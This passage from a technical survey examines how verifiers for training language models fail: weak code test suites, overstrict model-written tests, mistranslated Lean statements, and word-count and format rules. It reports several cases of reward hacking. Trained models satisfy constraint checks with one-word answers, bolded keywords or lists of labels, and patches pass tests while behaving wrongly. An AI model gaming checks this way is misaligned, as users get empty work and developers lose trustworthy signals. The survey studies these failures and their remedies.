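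Zhang also examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests. Only 47.57% were actually wrong, so the raw count of "false passes" was about twice the true number. In the other cases, the extra tests were faulty, used inputs that the task didn't allow, enforced a convention it hadn't stated, or ran into resource limits. For two other small models, the share of programs that were actually wrong was 45% and 63%. A larger suite therefore catches more wrong programs but also rejects some that are good enough.

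These errors are easy to locate before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the base model and counted how many of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. On exercises with any such failures, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. A weak suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so the error is systematic, and a developer can repair the worst suites first.

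### Repairing real software

In SWE-bench, a model writes a patch, or code change, to resolve a bug report or feature request from a real open-source project. The checker applies the patch but runs only the test files that the project's developers modified when they fixed the same issue. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all of the developers' tests and found that 7.8% of the passing patches were wrong, on average across three tools.

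The developers' tests have gaps too. Yu, Cao and colleagues (*SWE-ABS*, 2026) strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people had screened for quality. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed before and cut the leading system's score from 78.80% to 62.20%. Stronger tests can also be too strict. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the first version of the new tests required behaviour specific to the reference patch on 53 of the 500 tasks. Yu and colleagues revised or removed those tests before producing the results above.

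In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a model search 49 of these tasks for patches that pass the tests but behave differently from the reference patch. Rajan ran both patches on further inputs to determine whether they differed.

| Model that searched for patches | Tasks that accept a patch that differs on some input | Tasks where it differs on an input the bug report describes |
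|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing the reference patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Every row uses the same tests, so these rates depend on the searcher as well as on the suite. The last column is a more reliable measure of real errors, because a patch that differs from the reference on some unrelated input may be a valid alternative. An earlier version of the audit gave 28.6% for the first row, and some papers still cite roughly that figure. Rajan lowered it after finding that the supposedly wrong patches on three of the 14 tasks were the correct fix.

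A search for bad patches shows what a test suite would allow, which is quite different from what ends up in training data. Rajan therefore also checked 873 solutions from the data behind SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, all selected because they passed the tests. Of these, 19.4% gave a different result from the reference on a case that the bug report describes. Most of the differences were harmless, such as a different ordering, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% of the solutions to be wrong. The corresponding figures for two other public training sets were 5.4% and 2.3%. One wrong fix still set a cookie for every subdomain of a website when the user had chosen the setting that should prevent this. The percentages are approximate because no person reviewed these cases. They are far below the 22.4% to 57.8% of tasks on which a deliberate search found a patch that differs on some input.

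Models can also learn to satisfy tests deliberately without doing the task, which makes any gap in a suite more dangerous.

Human-written test suites also reject correct solutions. OpenAI had engineers review 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks on which its models' results were inconsistent, and at least 59.4% of them had tests that did this, according to Rajan. Those tasks were unusually suspicious, so the rate for the full set is surely lower. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a newer benchmark of the same kind, repaired or removed 480 of its original 731 tasks. Rajan then attacked 100 of the remaining tasks and, for 23 of them, found a wrong patch that passes the tests.

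### Tests that models write

Most programming requests come without tests. To train on these requests, developers have a model write the tests as well as the code, but they then need a way to check the tests.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2024), in *PLUM*, had GPT-4 write both a solution and a set of tests for each request, and kept the tests only if the solution passed them. Between 42% and 64% survived, depending on the source of the requests. The model in training then wrote 20 or more programs per request. Those that passed every test became chosen outputs, and those that failed at least one became rejected outputs. PLUM discarded code that couldn't run, because using it as a rejected output did not reliably help. With DPO, one model's score on HumanEval rose from 83.5% to 86.0%. Training on the correct programs alone gave 84.1%, about three problems fewer than DPO.

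Checking tests against a solution catches careless mistakes but not a misunderstanding that appears in both. If GPT-4 writes the solution and the tests, and takes "sort" to mean "sort and remove duplicates", the solution will pass even though both are wrong.

*CodeDPO*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), does without the trusted solution. A model writes 15 programs and 15 tests for each task, and the system runs them against each other. Programs gain credit for passing credible tests, and tests gain credit when credible programs pass them. Every program $c$ and test $t$ starts with a score $s$ of 1, and each round replaces the scores with

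$$s'(c)=(1-d)\,s(c)+d\sum_{t\,:\,c\text{ passes }t}s(t),\qquad s'(t)=(1-d)\,s(t)+d\sum_{c\,:\,c\text{ passes }t}s(c)$$

with $d=0.85$. After ten rounds, pairs of high- and low-scoring programs become training data for DPO.

The method relies on correct programs agreeing with each other more than wrong ones do. Suppose one correct sorting program passes only a correct test, while two programs that drop duplicates pass only a test that wrongly expects duplicates to be dropped. After one round, the correct test still scores 1, but the wrong test scores $0.15+0.85\times2=1.85$. After two rounds, the correct program scores 1 and each faulty one about 1.72. DPO would then train the model to drop duplicates. Programs with random errors rarely agree like this, but programs that share a common misreading of the task easily could.

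CodeDPO also used one model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, to write all the programs and tests, then trained other models on them, so the data was not strictly self-generated. *DSTC* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used only programs and tests written by the model being trained. The paper starts from the finding that a stronger model judged only 48% of the responses in an existing dataset of this kind to be correct.

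DSTC runs every program against every test and chooses the program that passes the most tests. Of the tests this program passes, it picks the one that the fewest other programs pass. The rejected output pairs a test that most programs pass with a poor program that fails it. Training treats each program and its test as a single text. This helps limit the damage from bad tests, because "this program passes this test" is true even when the test is wrong. Liu, Zhang and colleagues report improvements on HumanEval, MBPP and a harder benchmark, though training still relies on passing as a sign of correctness.

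More recent evidence shows that such tests can be unreliable. In the audit, Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block the wrong patches. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the correct patch. Asking a model to judge the tests could not replace running them. When a model judge said a test would block a wrong patch, it was right in 31 of the 61 cases that execution could settle. Newer models do better when execution filters their tests. In a later round, Rajan obtained tests that passed on the reference and failed on the wrong patch for 290 of 324 wrong patches.

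### Checking one function at a time

A single verdict on a whole program doesn't show which part is wrong. Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, tried labelling each function separately. In their method, STEP-KTODER, a strong model splits a reference solution into functions and writes tests for each, keeping only the tests the reference passes. The model being trained then writes its own versions of the functions. The system inserts these into the reference program one at a time, so a mistake in one can't make another fail.

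The labels locate faults well. When Nechnech and colleagues replaced the functions labeled faulty in failing programs with the reference versions, 74.9% of the programs passed. Replacing randomly chosen functions repaired 32.9%, and replacing functions labeled correct repaired 1.2%.

Many programs passed the full suite although one of their functions failed its own tests. A training set with 6,422 programs written by a three-billion-parameter model contained 1,397 such conflicts. Some of these functions are wrong in ways the suite never tests, like the sorting function that drops duplicates. Other faults may be harmless because the rest of the program never triggers them. Training with the conflicts raised the model's score on the hard version of BigCodeBench from 11.5% to 12.8%, while ignoring them left it at 11.5%. This relative gain of 11.3% amounts to only two more solved problems, although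 the advantage held across three random seeds.

Nechnech and colleagues also replaced the test results with labels from a language model, GPT-5.4 mini. It labelled 94.1% of the failing functions correctly, but only 52.2% of the passing ones. Training on its labels gave worse results, especially on the harder benchmarks. Language models had done fairly well at recognising equivalent answers when they could see a reference, but deciding whether unfamiliar code works is a different task, and running the code is cheaper and more accurate.

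### Verifiers for agent tasks

Models increasingly act as agents that use software tools to carry out tasks such as changing a booking or repairing a server. A verifier for such a task has to examine what the agent changed. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a coding model writes this verifier from the task description and the environment's initial state, before any agent attempts the task.

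The verifier may need to check things that the task doesn't mention. If a customer wants a refund, for example, company policy may require the agent to ask for confirmation first. Veritas therefore provides a library of such rules. It also tells the coding model exactly what evidence the verifier will receive. It gives changes in the environment, such as database updates, priority over what the agent wrote, because an agent can write "the booking is canceled" without canceling anything.

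Zhang, Bai and colleagues measured agreement with the official verifiers on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They counted a missing verdict as an error. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, Veritas scored 0.79, and the best of seven general-purpose coding systems using the same model scored 0.73. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a command line, the scores were 0.47 and 0.39. The verifiers that Veritas wrote for Terminal-Bench accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, all of which were correct. The official verifiers more often made the opposite mistake and accepted wrong work.

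This fits Rajan's result and a pattern that Gupta and Joshi also describe, in which who writes the checker affects whether it is too strict or too lenient. Models that write tests tend to demand details the task never specified, while people tend to leave cases out. A strict verifier might be tolerable in training if enough correct attempts still passed, but one that rejects every correct attempt at a task leaves nothing to reward. Nobody has yet used Veritas in a training loop.

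### When a proof replaces the tests

In principle, a proof can cover every input, including those that tests miss. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, people and models write statements and proofs precisely enough for a small program, the kernel, to check every step. If the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from Lean's rules.

But someone still has to write the statement. Suppose the specification for the sorting function requires the output to be in ascending order and to contain a number exactly when the input does. The function that drops duplicates satisfies this specification for every possible list. A model could prove this in Lean, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof. The specification should also have required each number to appear as often as it does in the input, which is easy to overlook.

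Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for mistakes of this kind in five collections of mathematics problems that people or models had translated into Lean. Some translations left out a necessary condition. One problem required a proof of an inequality and the cases where equality holds, but the Lean version contained only the inequality. Other translations were wrong because of Lean's conventions. Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, and division by zero as 0, so a formula that looks right on paper can mean something else in Lean.

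Automatic checks produced 4,833 warnings across roughly 10,000 problems. The total includes several versions of the same collections, and many warnings may be harmless, so it is not an error rate. In 398 cases, the checks produced a formal certificate that the statement was impossible to prove or trivially true.

These faults can raise or lower scores. A weakened statement is easier to prove than the original problem. Harmonic's Aristotle system solved one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems by proving a weaker version than Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed the mistake until the system found the easy proof. A false statement can never be proved. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two proof-writing models 20 such statements, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two. In training, a model could not have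 earned any reward on the uncorrected versions.

If a problem has only one answer but Lean accepts proofs for two different answers, the problem's translation into Lean must be wrong. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) uses this as an automatic test. The test flagged 5.4% of the formal statements written by three open translation models, and 1.8% of the problems when GPT-5.6 Sol translated them. Passing the test doesn't show that a statement is correct, since a faulty one may still allow only one answer. The test also doesn't apply to problems with several correct answers.

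## Heuristic filters and format rules: when a check measures a stand-in for quality

Developers can test code by running it, but they cannot run an essay or a piece of advice, so their rules for such text rely on features a program can count, such as words, paragraphs and repeated phrases. A heuristic filter accepts or rejects an output based on such a feature, assuming that the feature tends to go with quality. A format rule uses similar counts to check whether the output has something the prompt asked for, such as three bullet points.

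### Common filters

SkillWeave uses a version of each filter in the table below. Only the last threshold comes from SkillWeave, and the others are made up for illustration.

| Filter | Example of a rule | Good text it rejects | Bad text it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | At least 20 words | "Canberra", when someone asks for Australia's capital | A padded answer that never reaches the point |
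| Repetition | No sentence appears twice | A song with a chorus | One idea reworded ten times |
| Banned words | No "I cannot" | An honest "I cannot open that link" | A needless refusal in other words |
| Keyword count | The topic word appears three times | An answer that uses "it" instead | A string of keywords |
| Paragraph structure | Three to six paragraphs | A haiku | Four unrelated paragraphs |
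| Outlying scores | Reward-model score between the 10th and 90th percentiles | One of the best answers | A poor answer among worse ones |

Shi and colleagues give no word limits for their length filter. Their percentile rule compares outputs only with each other, so it discards about a fifth of them whether they are all excellent or all terrible.

### A lost dog in 100 words

Suppose someone asks for a 100-word story about a lost dog that uses "harbour" twice. A program can count the words, count the uses of "harbour" and look for "dog". This text passes:

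> This is a story about a lost dog. Dogs are popular animals. Some dogs get lost and others do not. A harbour is a place where boats stop. There are many kinds of boats, including large ones and small ones. The weather can be good or bad. People often eat lunch around noon. Another harbour may be found somewhere else. Tuesday comes after Monday. Shoes are useful for walking. Most houses have at least one door. Bread contains flour. Stories usually have a beginning, a middle and an end. This one also has several words. The dog was still lost.

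It has exactly 100 words and never repeats a sentence, but it isn't a story. The program rejects the following text, which has 104 words:

> Every evening the ferry brought Joan's neighbours home, and the old dog met it at the harbour wall, though nobody had seen him before October. He sniffed each passenger, then lay down. Joan put up posters. No one called.
>
> In December the ferry stopped for the winter. The dog went on waiting. Joan carried down a blanket, then soup, then a chair.
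>
> On the last night of the year he stood, looked once across the black harbour, and followed her up the hill. At the door he sniffed her hands, carefully, as he had sniffed all the others. Then he lay down.

Most people who ask for 100 words would be happy with 104, and a tolerance of five words would fix this error. The count also depends on how words are defined, since a program that splits them at apostrophes would count 105. But changing the word limit would not fix the problem with the first text, which meets the limit exactly.

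When the user asks for a story that uses "harbour" twice, meeting that request is a necessary condition. A story that uses the word once has failed part of the task, however good it is, but using it twice doesn't guarantee that the story succeeds at anything else. The user never asked for a story without repeated sentences, so avoiding them is only a correlate of quality. Careless text often repeats itself, but so do ballads, so a repeated sentence is weak evidence against a story.

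### IFEval: instructions a program can check

Rules are safer when they check necessary conditions, and a widely used benchmark consists entirely of such checks. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) lists 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, including word limits, required and forbidden keywords, numbers of paragraphs, all-lowercase text and a ban on commas. It gives "write with a funny tone" as an example of an instruction without a clear standard.

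The benchmark, IFEval, has 541 prompts, each with one or more of these instructions. Zhou and colleagues added the instructions to ordinary requests at random, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, then edited every prompt by hand. In one prompt, the model must repeat the request word for word before suggesting a funny, memorable name for a new time zone. The program checks the repetition but not whether the name is funny.

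Even these simple checks make mistakes. If a prompt requires an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that line in bold, the formatting symbols prevent an exact match. Zhou and colleagues therefore also report a loose score, which tests eight versions of each output, with and without its bold markers, first line and last line, and accepts the output if any version passes. This reduces false negatives but can create false positives, because an answer that exceeds its word limit may pass once the program deletes the first line. The effect on the totals was small, with GPT-4 following every instruction in 76.9% of prompts on the strict score and 79.3% on the loose one.

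### Do the skills carry over to new constraints?

By 2025, models with as few as two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that these models had mostly learned IFEval's 25 instruction types. They wrote 58 new constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, and attached them to 300 real, previously unreleased user requests. On this benchmark, IFBench, leading models of the time such as GPT-4.1 scored below 50%.

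Pyatkin and colleagues then wrote another 29 constraints for training, called IFTrain, and combined them with those from IFEval. They trained models with GRPO on about 60,000 to 100,000 prompts, rewarding each output for the constraints it satisfied. The table gives results for the eight-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. For the last row, they added a reward model that scores the whole answer.

| Training | IFEval (types seen in training) | IFBench (new types) | AlpacaEval 2 (open instructions) |
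|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Rules only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Rules and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The 19-point rise on IFBench shows that the models learned more than how to satisfy the specific constraints they trained on. Still, the new constraints are fairly similar to the old ones. The same team wrote both sets, and designed the training set to cover basic skills that models lacked, such as counting and copying, which IFBench also tests. Generalisation was imperfect even within one type of constraint. Models trained on one range, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences, did consistently worse on another range, such as 1 to 20, than models whose training had covered it.

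A comparison of training methods also suggests a difference between seen and unseen constraints. Starting from the same model and using the same prompts and checks, GRPO reached 89.7% on IFEval and DPO only 79.7%. On IFBench they scored 30.6% and 29.3%, a difference of about four prompts. Nearly all of GRPO's advantage was therefore on constraint types from the training set. The DPO pairs came from five other models, so this comparison does not test DPO on self-generated data.

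### When the constraint displaces the request

The AlpacaEval scores fall because the reward depends only on the constraints, so an answer that meets them gets the same reward whether or not it fulfils the request. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks how a flower shop should set its prices and requires at least 972 words, several keywords and some highlighted passages. The trained model repeatedly wrote the keywords in bold and never addressed the prices.

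In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) tracked this change by training Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on IFTrain and measuring its answers to held-out prompts every ten steps. The median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 by step 180 and to 18 by step 390. When one prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word repeated more than four times, the model received full marks for writing "China".

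At step 180, its IFBench score had risen by 16 points, while its scores on two broader benchmarks, whose criteria also cover content, had fallen by 1.8 and 0.8 points. Those losses are small enough to be noise, so the collapse in length is much stronger evidence of harm than the benchmark scores.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, measured quality separately from constraint satisfaction. They trained three small models, two of them in two modes, for five set-ups in total. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, rated the answers from 1 to 10. After training on rules alone, the average share of IFBench prompts with every constraint satisfied rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while average quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

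Some loss of quality is unavoidable, since even the best summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet will be poor. But this can't explain the whole drop, because quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the models satisfied the constraints both before and after training. In one case, the user asked for an explanation of a Python function, with no word used more than five times. Before training, the model wrote a sound explanation that met the limit and scored 7. After training, it answered "config", which also met the limit but scored 1.

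Yoon and colleagues also tested the models on three benchmarks with broader criteria, scoring each of the five set-ups on nine measures. Training on rules alone improved only 14 of the 45 results. Format scores rose in four set-ups, but scores for usefulness and factual accuracy fell in all five. Six of the 14 improvements came from one set-up, a four-billion-parameter model that reasons before it answers.

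Much larger models can show the same behaviour. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one IFBench request well when it had no constraint, and three model judges gave the answer an average score of 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which scored 2 but counted as a success on the benchmark. Among the leading models that Yoon and colleagues tested, those with higher constraint scores tended to have lower quality. The firm Artificial Analysis nevertheless measures instruction following by the IFBench constraint score alone.

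### Attempts to reward the rest of the answer

Pyatkin and colleagues restored most of the AlpacaEval score by adding a reward model. They describe the resulting drop in instruction following as slight, but the table shows that about three-quarters of the gain on IFBench disappeared.

Goldstein and colleagues instead added requirements for the content of the answer. Their training set, LIFT-Train, contains prompts for documents on given topics and specifies what each section must cover. Programs check the countable constraints, and a language model checks the content. In training, the median answer stayed above 389 words, and no high-scoring answer had fewer than 30. The model judge wrongly accepted 45 of 78 passages that human annotators had rejected, but it could still prevent one-word answers, which are much easier to recognise. However, IFBench performance rose by only 0.8 points, so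 this training avoided the shortcut without teaching much of what IFTrain teaches.

The method that Yoon and colleagues propose, CALIF, needs no judge. It relies on the idea that a real answer should be fairly probable given the request without its constraints, whereas "config" is an unlikely explanation of a function. Let $r$ be the share of constraints that an answer satisfies, and $\ell$ its average log-probability per token, or piece of text, when the untrained model is given only the request. That model also writes two reference answers in advance, one with the constraints in the prompt and one without, whose values of $\ell$ are $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$. Usually $\ell_0$ is the lower of the two, and the reward is then

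$$R=\begin{cases} r & \text{if } \ell<\ell_0\\ r+0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0\le\ell\le\ell_1 \text{ and } r>0\\ 0 & \text{if } \ell>\ell_1\end{cases}$$

with no bonus for an answer that satisfies no constraint. An answer like "config" keeps its reward for the constraints but misses the bonus. Since GRPO compares outputs for the same prompt, even a bonus of 0.1 favours a proper answer over a one-word answer that satisfies the same constraints.

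The upper limit is there because probability is another stand-in for quality. When Yoon and colleagues simply rewarded higher probability, one model learned to write long, repetitive text, which is very predictable. Its answers grew from an average of 485 tokens to 1,677, and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. With both limits in place, average quality across the five set-ups was 4.59, slightly above its starting level. Constraint satisfaction rose by 7.7 points, less than half the gain from rules alone.

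Neither repair removes the need to watch for shortcuts. In *IFDECORATOR*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts designed to elicit shortcuts. One prompt asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets, "like <<title>>", and a second program checks whether the answer merely copies "<<title>>". Models took such shortcuts on 14.53% of the prompts after ordinary training, and on 7.60% when the reward also required a language model to confirm that the answer met the user's intent. Guo and colleagues kept these tests out of the reward because a model trained against them could learn to avoid the particular patterns they detect.

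### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

A stand-in can be much closer to the real goal than a word count is and still fail. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model must find a general rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car".

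Many different rules can be correct, so the program applies the model's rule to the trains and checks whether it gives the right labels, rather than comparing it with a stored rule. But the model already has these labels, so it can answer "train0 is eastbound, train3 is eastbound" and so on through the list. This answer passes without explaining anything, just as a program can pass its tests by storing the expected output of each one.

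GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, gave such answers on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles (74%) and found a real rule on 3%. The full-size GPT-5 gave one such answer and solved half the puzzles. Some lists looked like rules, for example that a train is eastbound if it contains one of several cars identified by name.

To detect the lists, Helff and colleagues renamed every train and car but left the colours and other properties unchanged, so that a rule about red cars still gives the right labels but a list of old names fails. They then trained two copies of Olmo 3, a seven-billion-parameter model, for about 500 steps, rewarding one using the original check and the other using the check with new names. For the copy trained on the original check, scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. The original score then kept rising while the score with new names levelled off, and by the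 end they were 3.5 points apart, out of a maximum reward of 10. For the copy trained on the check with new names, the gap stayed near zero.

This controlled comparison is better evidence than the survey of existing models. In the survey, Helff and colleagues found no lists from models they believed had not been trained with RLVR, and concluded that only RLVR-trained models show the behaviour. But they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three Olmo models they tested produced no lists despite RLVR training. The controlled comparison shows that a weak check can cause the behaviour, at least on these puzzles, but not that it always will.

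The stronger check doesn't fully test for a general rule either. A model could describe each eastbound train car by car and join the descriptions with "or". Renaming doesn't change those descriptions, so the answer would pass as long as no westbound train matched any of them. Testing the rule on trains the model hadn't seen would catch many such answers.

### Where simple rules are enough

Sometimes the format is most of what the user needs, and a rule that checks it tests the requirement directly. If another program will read the output, a missing bracket can make a correct answer useless. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), three annotators sorted 2,500 responses from a company's internal language-model service by their main failure. Violations of structure, data format or length made up 21.0%.

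Heuristics are also useful for catching plainly broken text. In an instruction-following test for Arabic-centred models, *Jais 2* (2026) gives a response zero if it is in the wrong language, incoherent or excessively repetitive, no matter how many explicit instructions it follows. Incoherence is hard to define in a program, but the other two faults are fairly easy to detect, and few users would want a response with either.

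These filters work best on text from a model that has not trained against them. A minimum length removes answers that broke off by accident, and losing the few good short answers may do little harm. In a self-training loop, the same filter influences what the model learns to write in the next round. The model can meet a minimum length by padding its answers, just as it met the limit on repeated words by writing almost nothing.

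Developers can also leave a simple measure out of the reward and monitor it for warning signs. A word counter was enough to show that, by step 390 of the IFTrain run, 38% of the answers had fewer than 30 words but still scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Repetition is as easy to measure. In the model that learned to write predictable text, the share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 0.713 before training to 0.177.

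## Turning pass and fail verdicts into preference pairs

A verifier marks outputs one at a time, so developers who use DPO have to match a pass with a failure for each prompt.

### Which prompts produce pairs

Pang and colleagues built ten pairs for each GSM8K problem by going down its lists of correct and incorrect solutions in parallel, restarting a list when it ran out. They also added the human-written solution to each list of correct ones, so their data was not entirely self-generated. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, drew one correct and one incorrect solution at random. They also tried pairing every correct solution with every incorrect one, which made no substantial difference.

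If all the outputs for a prompt pass, or all fail, there is no pair to draw and the prompt drops out. When the model succeeds with probability $p$ and the developer samples $n$ outputs, the chance of getting at least one of each kind is

$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n$$

With eight samples, the chance of getting at least one pass and one fail is 99% for a problem that the model solves half the time, but only 34% for one that it solves 5% or 95% of the time. The training data therefore concentrates on problems of medium difficulty for the current model. Drawing more samples adds some of the harder and easier problems. With 30 samples, the chance for a problem solved 5% of the time rises to 79%.

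As the model improves, easy prompts stop producing the failures needed to form pairs. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Pang and colleagues had about 20,000 pairs in the first round, 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third, even though they made the sampling more random in the third. Lanchantin and colleagues lost roughly half of their mathematics prompts in each batch.

Losing these prompts may do little harm. In *HS-STAR*, Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 solutions per problem from a three-billion-parameter model to measure difficulty, then trained on one difficulty range at a time. Training only on problems with success rates above 87.5%, or only on those below 12.5%, gave much worse results than training on everything. Training only on the problems in between scored 0.2 points higher than training on the full set, and using the whole sampling budget on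 them improved results further.

Drawing a hundred samples per problem takes too much compute for routine use, so their practical method draws three and combines the pass rate with scores from a process reward model, which rates individual reasoning steps. This method beat the best alternative by 1.4 to 2.2 points on average for three of the models they tested. Some of that gain may come from the process reward model, which also helps choose the pairs. *MARGE* (2025) applies a similar filter to partial solutions, dropping those that the model almost always or almost never completes correctly.

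### Is the extra likelihood term necessary?

With the term that Pang and colleagues added to keep correct solutions probable, the full loss is

$$\text{loss}=\text{DPO loss}-\alpha\,\frac{\log p(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

where $|y_w|$ is the length of the chosen output and $\alpha$, which they set to 1, controls the strength of the term. The 11-point benefit on GSM8K did not carry over evenly to other tasks. On the MATH problems, plain DPO left accuracy at 12.4%, against 12.5% before training, while the version with the term reached 17.7%. On ARC the two versions scored 82.8% and 84.8%.

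*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to push the probabilities of both outputs in a preference pair towards zero. Since the probabilities of all outputs must sum to one, the lost probability goes to outputs outside the pair. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites an earlier finding that this shift is catastrophic only when the probability goes to responses with the opposite meaning. In mathematics, it might go to another correct solution, which would be harmless, or to a wrong one.

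Later evidence suggests that the term is not always needed. Lanchantin and colleagues added it to their DPO runs on mathematics and saw no benefit, which they attribute to the probability of correct solutions hardly falling in the first place. They replaced the training outputs at least every 100 steps, whereas Pang and colleagues trained for up to 5,000 steps on one fixed set of pairs. Fresh outputs could plausibly explain the difference, but the two teams also used different models, and neither tested this explanation directly.

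The term also has drawbacks. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that because $\alpha$ stays fixed during training, the term increasingly dominates the update, which pulls the model away from the reference copy and risks overfitting. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), DPO with such a term did about as well on general benchmarks as newer losses designed for the same problem, but it became worse at ranking chosen outputs above rejected ones. Lanchantin and colleagues noticed that dividing by length, as in the formula above, can favour short answers. A developer can easily check whether the term is worth adding by logging the probability of the chosen outputs during a plain DPO run.

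### Mathematics pairs and chat pairs in one model

Lanchantin and colleagues mainly studied how often the model should generate new training data. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and took mathematics problems from NuminaMath, a large collection, leaving out proofs and multiple-choice questions because answer matching handles them badly. They labelled the solutions with Math-Verify. For chat, they used real requests from ChatGPT users and scored the responses with a reward model, Athene-RM-8B. The highest-scoring response became the chosen output and the lowest-scoring one became the rejected output.

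In offline training, the original model generates all the outputs in advance, while in online training the current model generates new ones at every step. The semi-online runs updated the generating model every 5, 10 or 100 steps. The table gives accuracy on mathematics, in per cent.

| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath test set | AMC23 (competition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
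| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

The last four rows are all well ahead of offline DPO, but they are too close to rank against each other, given standard errors of 1.1 to 1.3 points on MATH500 and around 5 on AMC23. Chat showed the same pattern. On AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the judge, the score rose from 21.3 to 38.3 with offline DPO, to 60.1 with online DPO and to 55.0 with GRPO. Fresh data evidently matters more than the choice between pairs and GRPO. This favours rule-based verifiers, which need little enough compute to run at every step.

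Lanchantin and colleagues then tested whether training on one kind of task helps with the other, using online DPO throughout.

| Training | MATH500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 15.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 13.2 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
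| Both together | 57.3 | 31.7 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

The AlpacaEval column is probably mislabelled. It lists 32.0 and 62.8 for the untrained and chat-only models, but the paper's separate chat results list their AlpacaEval scores as 21.3 and 60.1 with the same judge. In those results, 32.0 and 62.8 are the models' Arena-Hard scores, from a different judge. Chat training raises the score by a wide margin whichever benchmark the column reports.

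Mathematics training helped a little with chat, possibly because the chat benchmarks include some mathematics and coding prompts. Chat training lowered the MATH500 score by 12.4 points, and when it followed mathematics training, it erased the entire gain from that training. The reward model's scores evidently did not preserve correctness. Training on both together kept nearly all of the mathematics gain and gave better chat scores than chat training alone. However, the combined run used 50,000 chat prompts instead of 1,000 and could last ten times as many steps, so the improvement in chat may have little to do with the mathematics labels.

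Both kinds of label also affected answer length. Chat answers grew longer because the reward model gives long ones higher scores. Mathematics answers sometimes became very short when the reference copy stayed fixed throughout training.

### What pass and fail leave out

Reward-model scores let a developer pair the best response with the worst. Pass/fail verdicts don't rank the responses that pass or the ones that fail, so a clear five-line solution gets the same label as an equally correct but rambling one with three abandoned attempts. The verdict also doesn't record why a response failed. The cause might be an arithmetic slip, a misreading of the question, or a correct answer in notation that the checker can't parse. In each case, DPO lowers the probability of the whole rejected response, including any correct steps.

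Careful selection can recover some of this information. From eight candidate programs, Nechnech and colleagues keep one that passes and one that fails. When choosing the failing program, they favor one with both working and faulty functions, because it shows which part caused the failure.

Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, instead combine the verdict with a process reward model in reinforcement learning. They rank the $G$ outputs for a prompt by correctness, then by the model's score within each group, and give the output at rank $k$ the advantage

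$$A=2-(k-1)\,\frac{4}{G-1}$$

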